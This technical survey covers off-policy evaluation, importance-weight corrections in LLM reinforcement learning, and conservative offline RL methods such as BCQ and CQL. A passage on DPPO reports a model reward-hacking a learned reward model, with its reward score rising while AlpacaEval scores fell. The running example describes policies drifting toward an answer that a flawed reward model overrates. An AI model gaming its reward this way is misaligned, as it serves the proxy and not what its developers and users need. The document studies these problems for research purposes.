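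The average weight can reveal this kind of gap. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that its expected value and the support divergence add up to 1. In the half-and-half case, when the log contains no C, the average weight is about 0.5, so half of the target policy's probability is missing from the log. C has support and is missing only by chance, but the estimate is no more reliable than if C had no support.

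Self-normalisation also helps when a learner uses the estimates to choose a policy. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) proposed it for this purpose in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* because plain weighting suffers from what they call propensity overfitting. In the example, a single logged C would make "always answer C" look better than "always answer A" even if C had earned only 0.09, because weighting would turn that reward into an estimate of 0.9. The self-normalised estimate would be 0.09.

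A related method subtracts a constant baseline from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) prove in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that, with the best baseline and a large enough log, this method is at least as accurate as self-normalisation. For "always answer C", the best baseline is C's own reward, 1.0, which would remove the variance entirely, but nobody can estimate it from a log that contains no C answers.

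The doubly robust estimator is called that because it is unbiased if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are accurate. Its standard error in the table is 40% of that of plain weighting, because the large weight multiplies only the model's error of 0.4 instead of the full reward. But when the log has no C, the estimate is just the model's prediction of 0.6, because there is no observed reward to correct it. For "always answer D", the estimate would be 3.0 in practically every log, because the reward model greatly overestimates D's reward. If an action has no support, accurate logging probabilities can't make up for an inaccurate model.

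### Learning from a log with gaps

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to choose a new policy from a log that lacks some actions. One is to restrict the new policy by setting the probability of every action the logging policy never takes to zero and rescaling the rest. With the all-A log, this allows only "always answer A", so the learner can't make things worse but can never find C. Restricting actions also adds computation, because the system must run the old logging policy for every new decision.

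Extrapolating rewards means filling in a reward for each unsupported action. A conservative learner fills in the lowest possible reward, which in the example again leads to A. A learner that uses a model's predictions can find good unlogged actions, but with the example's reward model it would choose D. The doubly robust estimator also uses a model's predictions for unsupported actions.

Restricting policies means allowing unsupported actions but capping their total probability. With a cap of 10% in the example, moving all of it from A to C would gain 0.02, and moving it to D would lose 0.08. The learner can enforce the cap using the average weight, so it doesn't need a list of unsupported actions. In practice, this amounts to tuning a constant added to every reward before weighting.

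The researchers tested these approaches on credit-card data and on CIFAR10, a set of labelled images. For the images, an action was a choice of label, and the log recorded a reward only for the chosen label. They concentrated the logging policies on fewer and fewer actions and set every probability below 0.01 to zero. Plain weighting got worse as more actions lost support, and shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 made it much worse. Restricting actions also did poorly, probably because it often excluded the best ones.

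Restricting policies and the doubly robust estimator did well on both datasets. When the researchers withheld input features from the reward model to make it less accurate, the doubly robust estimator deteriorated substantially, but restricting policies was unaffected because it doesn't use a reward model. With the constant tuned on complete reward data, its accuracy on CIFAR10 fell only from 88.4% to 85.2% as the share of unsupported actions rose from 43% to 81%. (The paper labels these figures error rates, but its best-tuned policies have the highest values.) Tuning the constant from the log alone gave 84.7% accuracy with 81% of actions unsupported.

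These results are encouraging for systems that face many similar situations. A label without support for one image can still appear in the log for other images, and a neural network can generalise from those examples. If the log contained only a single prompt that always received A, the network would have no examples of other actions to generalise from.

### Estimators for deterministic logging policies

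A deterministic logging policy is the extreme case because it gives every alternative action zero probability. Recent statistical methods often exclude such policies. For example, *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) lets analysts monitor estimates as data arrive, but requires the logging policy to give some probability to every action the target policy might take. Methods that do handle deterministic logs must rely on variation from a source other than the policy's own choices.

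*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) uses situations close to a decision boundary. If a company sends coupons only to customers above a certain score, those just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so comparing them shows the coupon's effect. This comparison is valid only near the cutoff, so to apply the result to everyone, the method assumes that the difference in average reward between two actions is the same in all situations. Narita and colleagues applied the method to the online marketplace Mercari and predicted that offering coupons to more customers would bring in more revenue than it cost.

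For ranked lists, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses the randomness of users' clicks to reweight logged outcomes. A site may always show a customer the same three products in the same order, but the customer might click on any of them. The importance weight is the probability of a click on a product under the new ranking policy divided by the probability under the old one. In the paper's toy example, a product with a 20% chance of a click under the old policy and 48% under the new one gets a weight of 2.4.

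Reweighting by click probabilities works only if every product that users might click under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old one, so it can't evaluate products the site never showed. It also assumes that what a user does after clicking, such as buying the product, doesn't depend on the other products in the list. The evaluator usually has to estimate the click probabilities, and errors in their ratio bias the result.

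*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses information from an earlier time. For example, a clinical guideline might rule out a treatment for patients in a certain condition today, while patients who looked alike a month ago have since received different treatments. The method calculates the weights from the probability of each treatment given the earlier condition, so every relevant treatment must have a nonzero probability given that condition. It also uses a reward model and assumes that, for a given treatment and earlier condition, the model's error doesn't depend on the patient's current condition.

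Data on rarely taken actions can also come from other sources. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) combines one hospital's log, for example, with logs from similar hospitals that used other treatments. Every treatment the new policy would choose must appear in at least one of these logs. The estimate is unbiased if the reward model's errors are the same at the other hospitals as at the first, which is hard to check for a treatment the first hospital has never used.

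Pooling is easier for language models if the same grader scores every response, because the reward then depends only on the prompt and the response, not on which model wrote it. Suppose a second model gives C 10% of the time, and the evaluator adds 1,000 of its answers to the original 1,000. The average logging probability of C is then about 0.05, so the weight on C falls from 10,000 to about 20 and the standard error from 3.2 to about 0.09. Pooling would work even if the first model never produced a C.

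### Bounds on what the log leaves open

If no such assumption is credible, an evaluator can still report a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into the part from supported actions, which the evaluator can estimate from the log, and the part from unsupported actions, which the evaluator can't. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second part lies between zero and the total probability that the target policy gives to unsupported actions. The width of the range is therefore that probability, or, for rewards on another scale, that probability times the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

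The table applies this to a large log in which every answer is A.

| Target policy | Part known from the log | Range for the value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% A, 10% C | 0.72 | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 90% A, 10% D | 0.72 | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 50% A, 50% C | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1.00 |

The policy that gives C 10% of the time and the one that gives D 10% of the time have the same range, because nothing in the log distinguishes C from D. The range includes 0.80, so the evaluator can't tell whether either policy would be better than always answering A.

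The method formally treats an action as supported if it has any nonzero probability, which is too lenient for a small log. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) therefore sets aside the outcomes that the logging policy explored poorly and computes two intervals, an inner one for the uncertainty due to poor exploration and an outer one for the uncertainty due to the limited number of records. More data of the same kind will help if the outer interval is wide, but if the inner one is wide, the practical remedy is to change how the data are collected. For 1,000 unrestricted answers without a C, an evaluator who sets C aside would report a range of 0 to 1 for "always answer C", which is far less misleading than an estimate of 0 with an apparent standard error of zero.

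*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) derives a high-probability lower bound on the value of a policy that the log covers reasonably well. An evaluator can then choose the policy with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimated value.

Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that an action's expected reward differs between two situations by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose C earned 0.95 on a similar prompt, and L times the distance is 0.1. C's reward on the example prompt is then between 0.85 and 1. The range for the policy that gives C 10% of the time shrinks from 0.72–0.82 to 0.805–0.82, which is enough to show that it beats "always answer A". Logged data can't be used to confirm the value of L where C has no support, so Khan and colleagues recommend calculating the range for several values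 of L to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

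## Rare tokens in language-model updates

Language-model training also uses importance weights, because the policy that generates the responses is never quite the same as the policy that learns from them. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) distinguishes two causes of this difference. One is policy lag, which builds up when a trainer reuses a batch for several updates. Lag also arises in asynchronous systems, where the sampler keeps generating with old parameters so that it and the trainer don't have to wait for each other.

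The other cause is numerical discrepancy. The sampling program and the training program add numbers in different orders and at limited precision, so they round differently. The total error in a token's log-probability is exactly the sum of the two parts:

log p(now) − log q = [log p(now) − log p(old)] + [log p(old) − log q]

Here q is the probability with which the sampling program drew the token, p(old) is the probability the training program assigns to that token using the sampler's parameters, and p(now) is the probability it assigns using the current parameters.

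The sampling and training programs usually assign a token similar probabilities, but for some tokens the difference is large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the sampling program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program's first choice was a colon and a new line. In a typical training run, the two programs' log-probabilities for the worst tokens differed by nearly 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

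### Why rare tokens suffer most

The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by p/q, the training-side probability divided by the sampling-side one. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite this ratio as

ratio = p + (1 − p) × exp(e)

where p is the training-side probability and e is the gap in log-odds between the two programs. (The log-odds of p are log(p/(1 − p)).) The factor 1 − p nearly cancels the gap for a likely token and leaves it almost intact for a rare one. In the running example, a gap of 2 gives answer A a ratio of 1.06 and answer C a ratio of 7.39. A gap of −2 gives A 0.99 and C 0.14.

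Rare tokens are unsafe because their gaps aren't smaller than those of other tokens. Yu and colleagues measured 12.3 million tokens from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Between uncertain and confident tokens, the typical size of e varied by a factor of only 1.8, while that of the log ratio varied by a factor of about 320,000.

Mixture-of-experts models have unusually large gaps, partly because a tiny rounding difference can change which experts process a token. On average, the two programs chose different experts in 3.7 of the model's 24 layers. The largest gap was 19.4, compared with 2.1 in an ordinary ("dense") model. But even where both programs chose the same experts, their logits differed about three times as much as the dense model's.

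Reinforcement learning made the tail heavier. After training, exp(e) on the same model had a mean of 7.07 and a mean square of 9.2 million. The sample held about 511,000 tokens, so a single token with a gap e of 14.6 could account for the entire mean square.

The factor 1 − p shrinks most of these extremes. The mean of (1 − p) × exp(e) is 0.16, and its mean square is 22.9. These figures enter the theoretical bound on the gradient's error, and they make the bound for exact correction more than 20 times what it would be with every ratio set to 1. Ratios above 1 account for 99.96% of the variance.

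### Fixed caps, masks and calibrated caps

Exact importance-sampling correction is too noisy, so trainers accept some bias to reduce the noise. Truncated importance sampling replaces any ratio above a fixed cap, often 2, with the cap. Masked importance sampling drops a token from the update if its ratio falls outside an interval. One such method, IcePop, uses an interval of 0.5 to 5.

Both rules treat a given ratio alike whatever the token's probability. But a cap of 2 lets exp(e) reach 100 for A and only 2 for C, so it tolerates a huge disagreement about a likely token and almost none about a rare one. The calibrated importance sampling of Yu and colleagues limits the gap instead. Capping exp(e) at 1 + L in the identity gives a cap on the ratio of

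1 + L × (1 − p)

where L is a constant, set to 2.3. The table shows the weight each method gives a token when the gap is 2.

| Answer | Exact ratio | Fixed cap of 2 | Mask outside 0.5–5 | Calibrated cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| B | 7.33 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.28 |
| C | 7.39 | 2.00 | 0 | 3.30 |

The researchers compared the methods by training three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics, with three runs per method. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

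| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| None, more precise FP16 numbers | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Mask (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated cap | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The calibrated cap has the highest average on all three models, but its lead over masking is only 0.4 to 0.9 points, similar to the variation between runs. The cap also had an advantage because the researchers tuned its settings on the first model, while the other methods used their defaults.

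Any cap makes the average update incorrect, because it only ever removes weight. The calibrated cap removes (1 − p) × (exp(e) − 1 − L) from a token whose gap exceeds the limit. On the first model before training, the calibrated cap produced a gradient bias of 0.0064, compared with 0.0078 for the fixed cap. It added 0.0081 to the variance, compared with 0.0132 for the exact ratio. Its bias was less than half that of the fixed cap for tokens with probabilities below 0.3, but greater for confident tokens.

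Which tokens the bias affects seems to matter a great deal. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated 4.3% of tokens, close to the calibrated cap's 3.8%, yet average accuracy fell to 8.9%. Raising very small ratios as well as capping large ones reduced average accuracy to 6.0%. The choice of L mattered less, as every value tested from 0.45 to 9.2 beat training without correction. The method also needs a small safeguard for near-certain tokens, where the cap would otherwise truncate rounding error. Without this safeguard, accuracy was 29.0%.

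All these token-level methods leave another bias because they correct the probability of each token given the text before it, but not the probability of that earlier text. Multiplying the ratios over the whole response would address this, but would cause the exponential growth in variance described earlier. When Yu and colleagues masked responses whose product of ratios fell outside 0.5 to 2, they lost 95% of all responses.

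### Clipping by ratio or by probability moved

The clipping rule in Proximal Policy Optimization has a similar flaw because it depends only on the probability ratio, usually with limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Qi and colleagues give two examples. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and the rule clips it, even though the probability has changed by only 0.0099. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change of 0.19, but the rule doesn't clip it because the ratio is 0.81.

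Clipping is meant to limit how far the whole distribution changes. One measure of that change is total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities. It equals half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, where the ratio is a token's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping uses a single token's ratio to estimate this average, and the estimate is poor when the vocabulary contains many rare tokens with volatile ratios.

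Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) limits the change in the distribution more directly. It blocks an update only if the update would push the token's probability further from its value at sampling and the distribution has already moved by more than a threshold. Computing the change across all tokens takes too much memory, so the simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. This can miss shifts among the other tokens, but a version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

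With a threshold of 0.15, DPPO allows the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 and blocks the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. With 0.2, the setting in most of the large experiments, it would allow both. Another version measures the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log of the probability ratio. The rise then scores 0.009 and the fall 0.18, so this version's threshold of 0.05 allows the rise and blocks the fall.

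If a batch contains a C with a positive advantage, training with the usual upper bound of 1.28 stops increasing C's probability once it reaches 0.000128, whereas DPPO with a threshold of 0.15 would keep increasing it until it reached about 0.15.

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% training accuracy. DPPO did so, but methods with no limit on policy change collapsed, even at a learning rate of about one in a million. A method that measured change from probabilities recomputed by the training program also collapsed. DPPO itself collapsed when it was switched to recomputed probabilities, which suggests that the limit must be measured from the probabilities the sampler used.

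At most 0.5% of updates caused the damage. These updates penalised tokens whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more, and blocking only them was enough to keep an otherwise unstable run going. The sampler had assigned a high probability to all of these tokens.

Most of the tokens that ordinary clipping blocked had probabilities below 0.15, and they included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". Removing both clipping bounds for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made training faster. Removing only the upper bound helped little, while removing only the lower one sped up training at first, but entropy then collapsed.

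In five larger experiments, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper bound and reached better final scores on AIME problems. With a learned reward model, DPPO raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, from 59.4% to 80.9%, compared with 77.1% with GRPO.

That last result comes from step 150. By step 450 the reward-model score had risen further, from 51.3 to 70.3, but AlpacaEval scores had fallen, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. A policy that learns faster can also exploit a flawed reward faster. In the running example, DPPO would let either C or D, if sampled, climb towards 0.15 in one batch.

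### Small on average, large when sampled

Some researchers complain that rare tokens dominate training, and they are right, even though the expected gradient for a rare token is tiny. In the running example, sampling C once raises its logit by about 0.206, but the average increase is only 0.00002 because the policy rarely samples C.

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves that the size of a sampled token's gradient is bounded above and below by multiples of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The bounds hold for the gradient at every layer's activations as well as at the logits. With equal advantages, sampling C once produces a logit gradient about 99 times as large as sampling A once.

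Even so, C doesn't dominate the total, because A appears about 9,900 times as often. A token's contribution to the total is its frequency times the size of its update. This is roughly p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero at both extremes. A broad group of tokens at positions where the model is uncertain dominates the total, and most of them are far more likely than C. Yang and colleagues put the boundary of their lowest group at 0.25.

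In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating those likely tokens directly. Tokens with positive advantages should become more probable, but in a normal update slightly fewer than half of the likely ones did.

Their simplest remedy multiplies each token's advantage by

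α × p + (1 − α)

With α at 0.3, the value used for the puzzles, C keeps 70% of its advantage and A keeps 99.7%. A second method, Lopti, updates tokens with probability below 0.5 first and the others afterwards, so the second pass can repair harm from the first. Lopti takes more computation, and reversing the order made training collapse.

On the puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 35.9% higher in relative terms with reweighting than with plain GRPO, 38.5% higher with Lopti and 46.2% higher with both. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Reweighting raised average scores from 39.0% to 40.0% on one training set and from 39.8% to 41.1% on another, and combining the methods brought no further gain. Values of α outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than plain GRPO on the puzzles.

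### When to dampen and when to protect

This advice can be reconciled with DPPO, which lets rare tokens change more, and Lp-Reg, which shields some of them from penalties, because the methods intervene at different points. Reweighting reduces a rare token's effect from the first update, whereas DPPO changes how far repeated updates can move the token's probability. A trainer could combine reweighting with DPPO, though neither paper tests this.

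Dampening a rare token's update makes sense when its advantage is a poor measure of whether the token helped. In GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so an odd word in a correct solution gets credit whether or not it helped. If the aim is to make a model's usual solutions more reliable, reducing that noise is worth losing some signal. Dampening also needn't narrow the range of problems the model can solve. After training on one dataset with reweighting, the share of AIME problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 28.9% to 35.6%, though this is a difference of only two problems.

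Protection makes sense when a trustworthy grader has identified a rare action as better and the policy is already nearly deterministic, as in a group of seven As and one C. Dampening would cut C's advantage from +0.175 to about +0.12, losing part of a signal that appears in one group in 1,250.

Before C appears, however, dampening helps it slightly. Penalties on B also take probability from C, so weakening them slows C's decline. If the grader is the flawed reward model, dampening is safer for all rare answers, because it also weakens the push towards D.

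### Competing explanations of collapse

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* provides the clearest evidence that numerical differences alone can ruin training. It describes VeXact, a system that makes the training and inference programs share the same model code and fixes the order of their calculations, so their probabilities match to the last bit. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model with and without VeXact, using each batch for only one update to rule out lag from reuse.

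With ordinary sampling software, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, whereas with VeXact it reached 0.753. VeXact is slower because its fixed calculation orders rule out some optimisations. In a test on a smaller model, a faster method that caps token ratios and rejects responses with large total mismatch closely tracked the VeXact run.

VeXact also complicates the case for dampening. In the first ten steps of another experiment, 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction with ordinary software and none did with VeXact. Yang and colleagues attribute wrong-way movement to interference between tokens, which matching the software wouldn't remove. The two results may not conflict, because the models, data and optimisers differed, but software mismatch could account for part of the problem that dampening corrects.

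More precise arithmetic is a partial measure. In the benchmark comparison above, FP16 raised average accuracy by at most 0.3 points over no correction.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the learning rate matters more. They found that mismatch and gradient noise grew together as training progressed, and that cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch. The lower rate slows early training, so their schedule keeps the higher one until response length jumps suddenly, which they treat as a warning sign. In their runs this happened around step 100, when responses grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. The schedule then repeatedly halves the rate, down to a tenth of its initial value. It stabilised training for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and improved their peak accuracy.

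Studies of fixed caps have produced conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues tried several importance-sampling corrections, and only a token-level cap avoided collapse. Qi and colleagues found that such caps made collapse happen sooner, and suspect that the caps remove too much of the signal from rare tokens.

The distinction between discrepancy and lag may explain some of this. Li and colleagues tested corrections on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which reached 46.5% accuracy on number puzzles when the sampler matched the trainer closely. With a low-precision sampler, the discrepancy stayed near 0.02 per token, and score centering, which subtracts the average gradient expected under the sampler's distribution, restored accuracy to 46.5%. With a sampler that kept its initial parameters, score centering reached only 12.2%, and adding importance weights raised accuracy to 32.0%.

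Lag is harder to correct because each biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which biases the next update more. How much the lag grows depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which is consistent with the benefit of smaller updates. But these runs lasted only 40 steps, too few to show whether the numerical discrepancy would also have grown, as the mismatch did in Zhang and colleagues' longer runs.

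Importance weights can interrupt this feedback only while the ratios remain fairly even. Li and colleagues measure how even they are with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average squared ratio. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below one half at step 11, the same step at which training with importance weights began to drift from on-policy training. Their method therefore stops relying on weights at that point and copies the trainer's current parameters to the sampler.

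## Learned critics and conservative value estimates

Importance weights can score only the actions that appear in the data, but a critic can score any action. For answer C in the running example, the critic's score is useful if the critic generalises well from similar prompts. If it doesn't, the mistake can't be detected from the data. Critics can also spread such mistakes to common actions, because they learn partly from their own predictions.

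### How one bad estimate spreads

In a task with several steps, most critics train on a target that combines one observed reward with a prediction of what comes next:

target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Training moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) toward r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward for the action just taken, s′ is the state it led to, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is the discount factor. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target includes the critic's own estimate. The log contains r and s′, but a′ comes from the policy being trained and may be an action that nobody ever took in s′.

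Suppose an earlier action earns no reward but leads to the example prompt. The log contains thousands of such cases, nearly all followed by answer A and its reward of 0.8. In Q-learning, a′ is the action with the highest estimated value. If the critic overrates D at 3.0, as the reward model does, the target for the earlier action is 0.99 × 3.0 = 2.97, although no answer is worth more than 1. The estimate for a common action is now badly wrong because of an answer that never occurs in the log. The action before that one gets a target of 2.94, and the discount removes only 1% of the value at each further step back.

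Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and gave three causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action, it may contain too few examples to show what usually follows the action, or training may give the action little weight because it is rare in the data. In training on a log from the example policy, an error on C counts about one ten-thousandth as much as an equal error on A.

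### Why the best-looking action is usually overrated

Q-learning takes a maximum over estimated action values, and an action is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is positive. Errors on untried actions therefore don't cancel out, which makes them more harmful.

Suppose a state has 100 untried actions with the same true value, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the 100 overestimates the true value by an average of 0.25. With 10 actions the average overestimate is 0.15, and with 100,000, about the size of a language model's vocabulary, it is 0.44.

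Bootstrapping then adds up these excesses. If every later state has 100 such actions, the total bias approaches

0.25 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 25

With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the true value can be at most 100, so a small random error per action has produced a bias equal to a quarter of the range of possible values.

Overestimates also lead to bad choices when the true values differ. Suppose the critic has learned from plentiful data that A is worth 0.8, and its estimates for 100 untried answers, all worth nothing, have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each untried answer has a 5% chance of being estimated above A, but there is a 99.6% chance that at least one will be. The actions with the least data have the largest errors, so a policy that maximises the critic's estimates tends to move towards them.

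A common defence against overestimation is to train several critics and use the lowest estimate. This works well if their errors are independent. But critics trained on the same data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and in experiments described below, even the lowest estimate from 20 critics was far too high.

### What new experience corrects

A system that can still act will discover many of its overestimates. If the critic rates D at 3.0, the policy gives D, receives a reward of 0, and the estimate falls. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error can even help here, because it makes the policy try unfamiliar actions.

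Underestimates can last much longer. If the critic rates C at 0.6 and A at 0.8, a policy that always takes the highest-rated answer will never try C, so training will never reveal that C is worth 1.0. The errors that remain after long training are therefore mostly underestimates of actions the policy rarely or never takes.

The usual remedy is to take a random action some of the time. If 1% of answers are random and there are four to choose from, C appears about once in 400 tries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a policy with the same 1% rate tries a given token about once in ten million steps at that position.

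In offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns only from a fixed log, nothing corrects either kind of error.

### The 2018 experiments and batch-constrained learning

Before 2018, researchers often described algorithms such as Q-learning as able to learn from any policy's data. In a paper first released that year, Fujimoto and colleagues tested this claim on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network chooses the joint movements and a critic scores them. Training adjusts the first network to raise the critic's score, which pushes it toward movements the critic overestimates.

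In each of three experiments, one agent acted and recorded data, and a second agent learned from the records without acting:

- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise in its movements, and the second learned from the full record.
- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained at the same time on exactly the same data, but only the first chose the movements.
- **Imitation.** A trained expert supplied a million steps.

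The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments. The concurrent experiment is the most striking, because the gap between them was large in every trial even though they had the same algorithm and the same data. In the imitation experiment, the second agent saw only expert behaviour but soon learned to make other movements that its critic overrated. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

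Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) addressed this by considering only actions similar to those in the data. A generative model proposes several likely actions for the current state, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the method takes the one the critic rates highest. BCQ imitates the data if there is one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if the number of proposals and the size of the adjustments are unlimited.

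Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a finite task where each action has one fixed result, a simplified version of BCQ does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, provided it starts from a recorded state and the records contain no gaps between steps. In their experiments, BCQ matched or beat the policy that produced the data every time. It also did much better than a noisy demonstrator that chose 30% of its actions at random.

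A follow-up paper, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019), adapted BCQ to Atari games, which have only a few possible actions. The adapted version discards any action whose estimated probability in the data is less than 0.3 times that of the most likely action. In the running example, this rule leaves only A. It would discard C even if the log contained a million Cs, as long as A remained more than about three times as common.

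On nine games, with 10 million steps from one partly trained agent, BCQ outperformed every other method tested, while standard Q-learning methods did poorly. But on most games BCQ only matched how the agent that produced the data performed without its random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as closer to "robust imitation" than to full reinforcement learning. Rishabh Agarwal, Dale Schuurmans and Mohammad Norouzi had obtained good results with standard methods on Atari, but they used 50 million steps from an agent's whole training history, which included many different policies and so covered far more alternative actions.

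### The loss in conservative Q-learning

BCQ excludes unfamiliar actions altogether. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keeps them but lowers their estimated values. The critic minimises

α × [average Q under μ − average Q on logged actions] + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The squared term is the ordinary critic loss, which fits the estimates to their targets. The first average lowers the values of actions drawn from a distribution μ, usually the policy in training. The second, which has a minus sign, raises the values of actions in the data. The constant α sets the strength of the correction.

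An action that is equally common under μ and in the data gets equal pushes down and up. An action that the policy favours but the data rarely contain gets mostly a downward push. For a one-step problem where the critic is a simple table, the solution is

Q(a) = average logged reward of a − α × (π(a)/β(a) − 1)

where μ is the policy π and β(a) is the action's share of the log. The ratio π(a)/β(a) is the importance weight. Instead of multiplying the reward by it, CQL subtracts an amount that grows with it.

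Kumar and colleagues mostly use a version that replaces the first average with a soft maximum over all actions, log Σ exp(Q(a)). This lowers the estimates for whichever actions currently have high ones, without needing a separate policy to specify those actions.

The table shows both versions for a log of a million answers from the example policy, with α = 0.001. Such a log contains about 100 Cs and almost certainly no Ds.

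| Answer | Share of log | Average logged reward | CQL value for a policy of 90% A and 10% C | CQL value with soft maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.99% | 0.8 | 0.8001 | 0.8004 |
| B | 1% | 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.001 | −0.50 |
| D | none | none | not determined | falls without limit |

With the soft maximum, C's estimated value ends up below B's, even though all 100 recorded Cs earned the highest possible reward. D has no data to counter the downward push, so its value keeps falling indefinitely if the values are stored in a table. In a neural network, the parameters D shares with other actions limit how far its value falls.

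### What the lower bound guarantees

Averaging the formula for Q(a) over the policy's actions gives

estimated value = true value − α × (Σ π(a)²/β(a) − 1)

if the logged averages are exact. The term in brackets is zero when the policy matches the data and positive otherwise. It is also the variance of the importance weights, so CQL deducts most from the policies that reweighting would estimate least precisely. For the policy of 90% A and 10% C, the bracket is about 100 and the estimate is 0.72, safely below the true value of 0.82.

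Kumar and colleagues prove the general version for tasks with many steps. With high probability, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value in every state in the data, under these conditions:

- μ is the policy being evaluated.
- The data include every action the policy might take.
- α is large enough for the deduction to exceed the random error from a finite dataset.

The basic proof assumes a tabular critic, and extensions cover linear critics and a simplified model of neural networks. A further theorem covers policies that change during training, provided they change slowly compared with the critic.

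The guarantee covers only the policy's average value, not the value of each action. In the table, A's value of 0.8001 and B's of 0.201 are slightly too high because the loss raises the values of actions that are more common in the data than under the policy. Without the term that raises values, the estimates are lower bounds for every action, but they are much more pessimistic.

Tests on three Hopper datasets show the difference. The table gives each method's predicted value minus the return its policy earned, so a positive number is an overestimate. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data.

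| Method | Medium and expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, soft maximum | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL without the raising term | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR | +66 | +1,399 | +4 |
| Lowest of 20 critics | +24,050 | +2,470 | +885,000 |

Only the estimates from the two versions of CQL stayed below the true value. With the lowest of two critics instead of 20, the overestimate on the medium data reached 26 trillion.

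### Performance in robot and game tasks

The main tests used D4RL, a collection of offline datasets for simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100. Kumar and colleagues found that CQL roughly matched the best earlier methods on data from a single policy and did far better than they did on data that combined several policies. On a mixture of random and expert Hopper data, CQL scored 110.5 and the best alternative scored 11.1.

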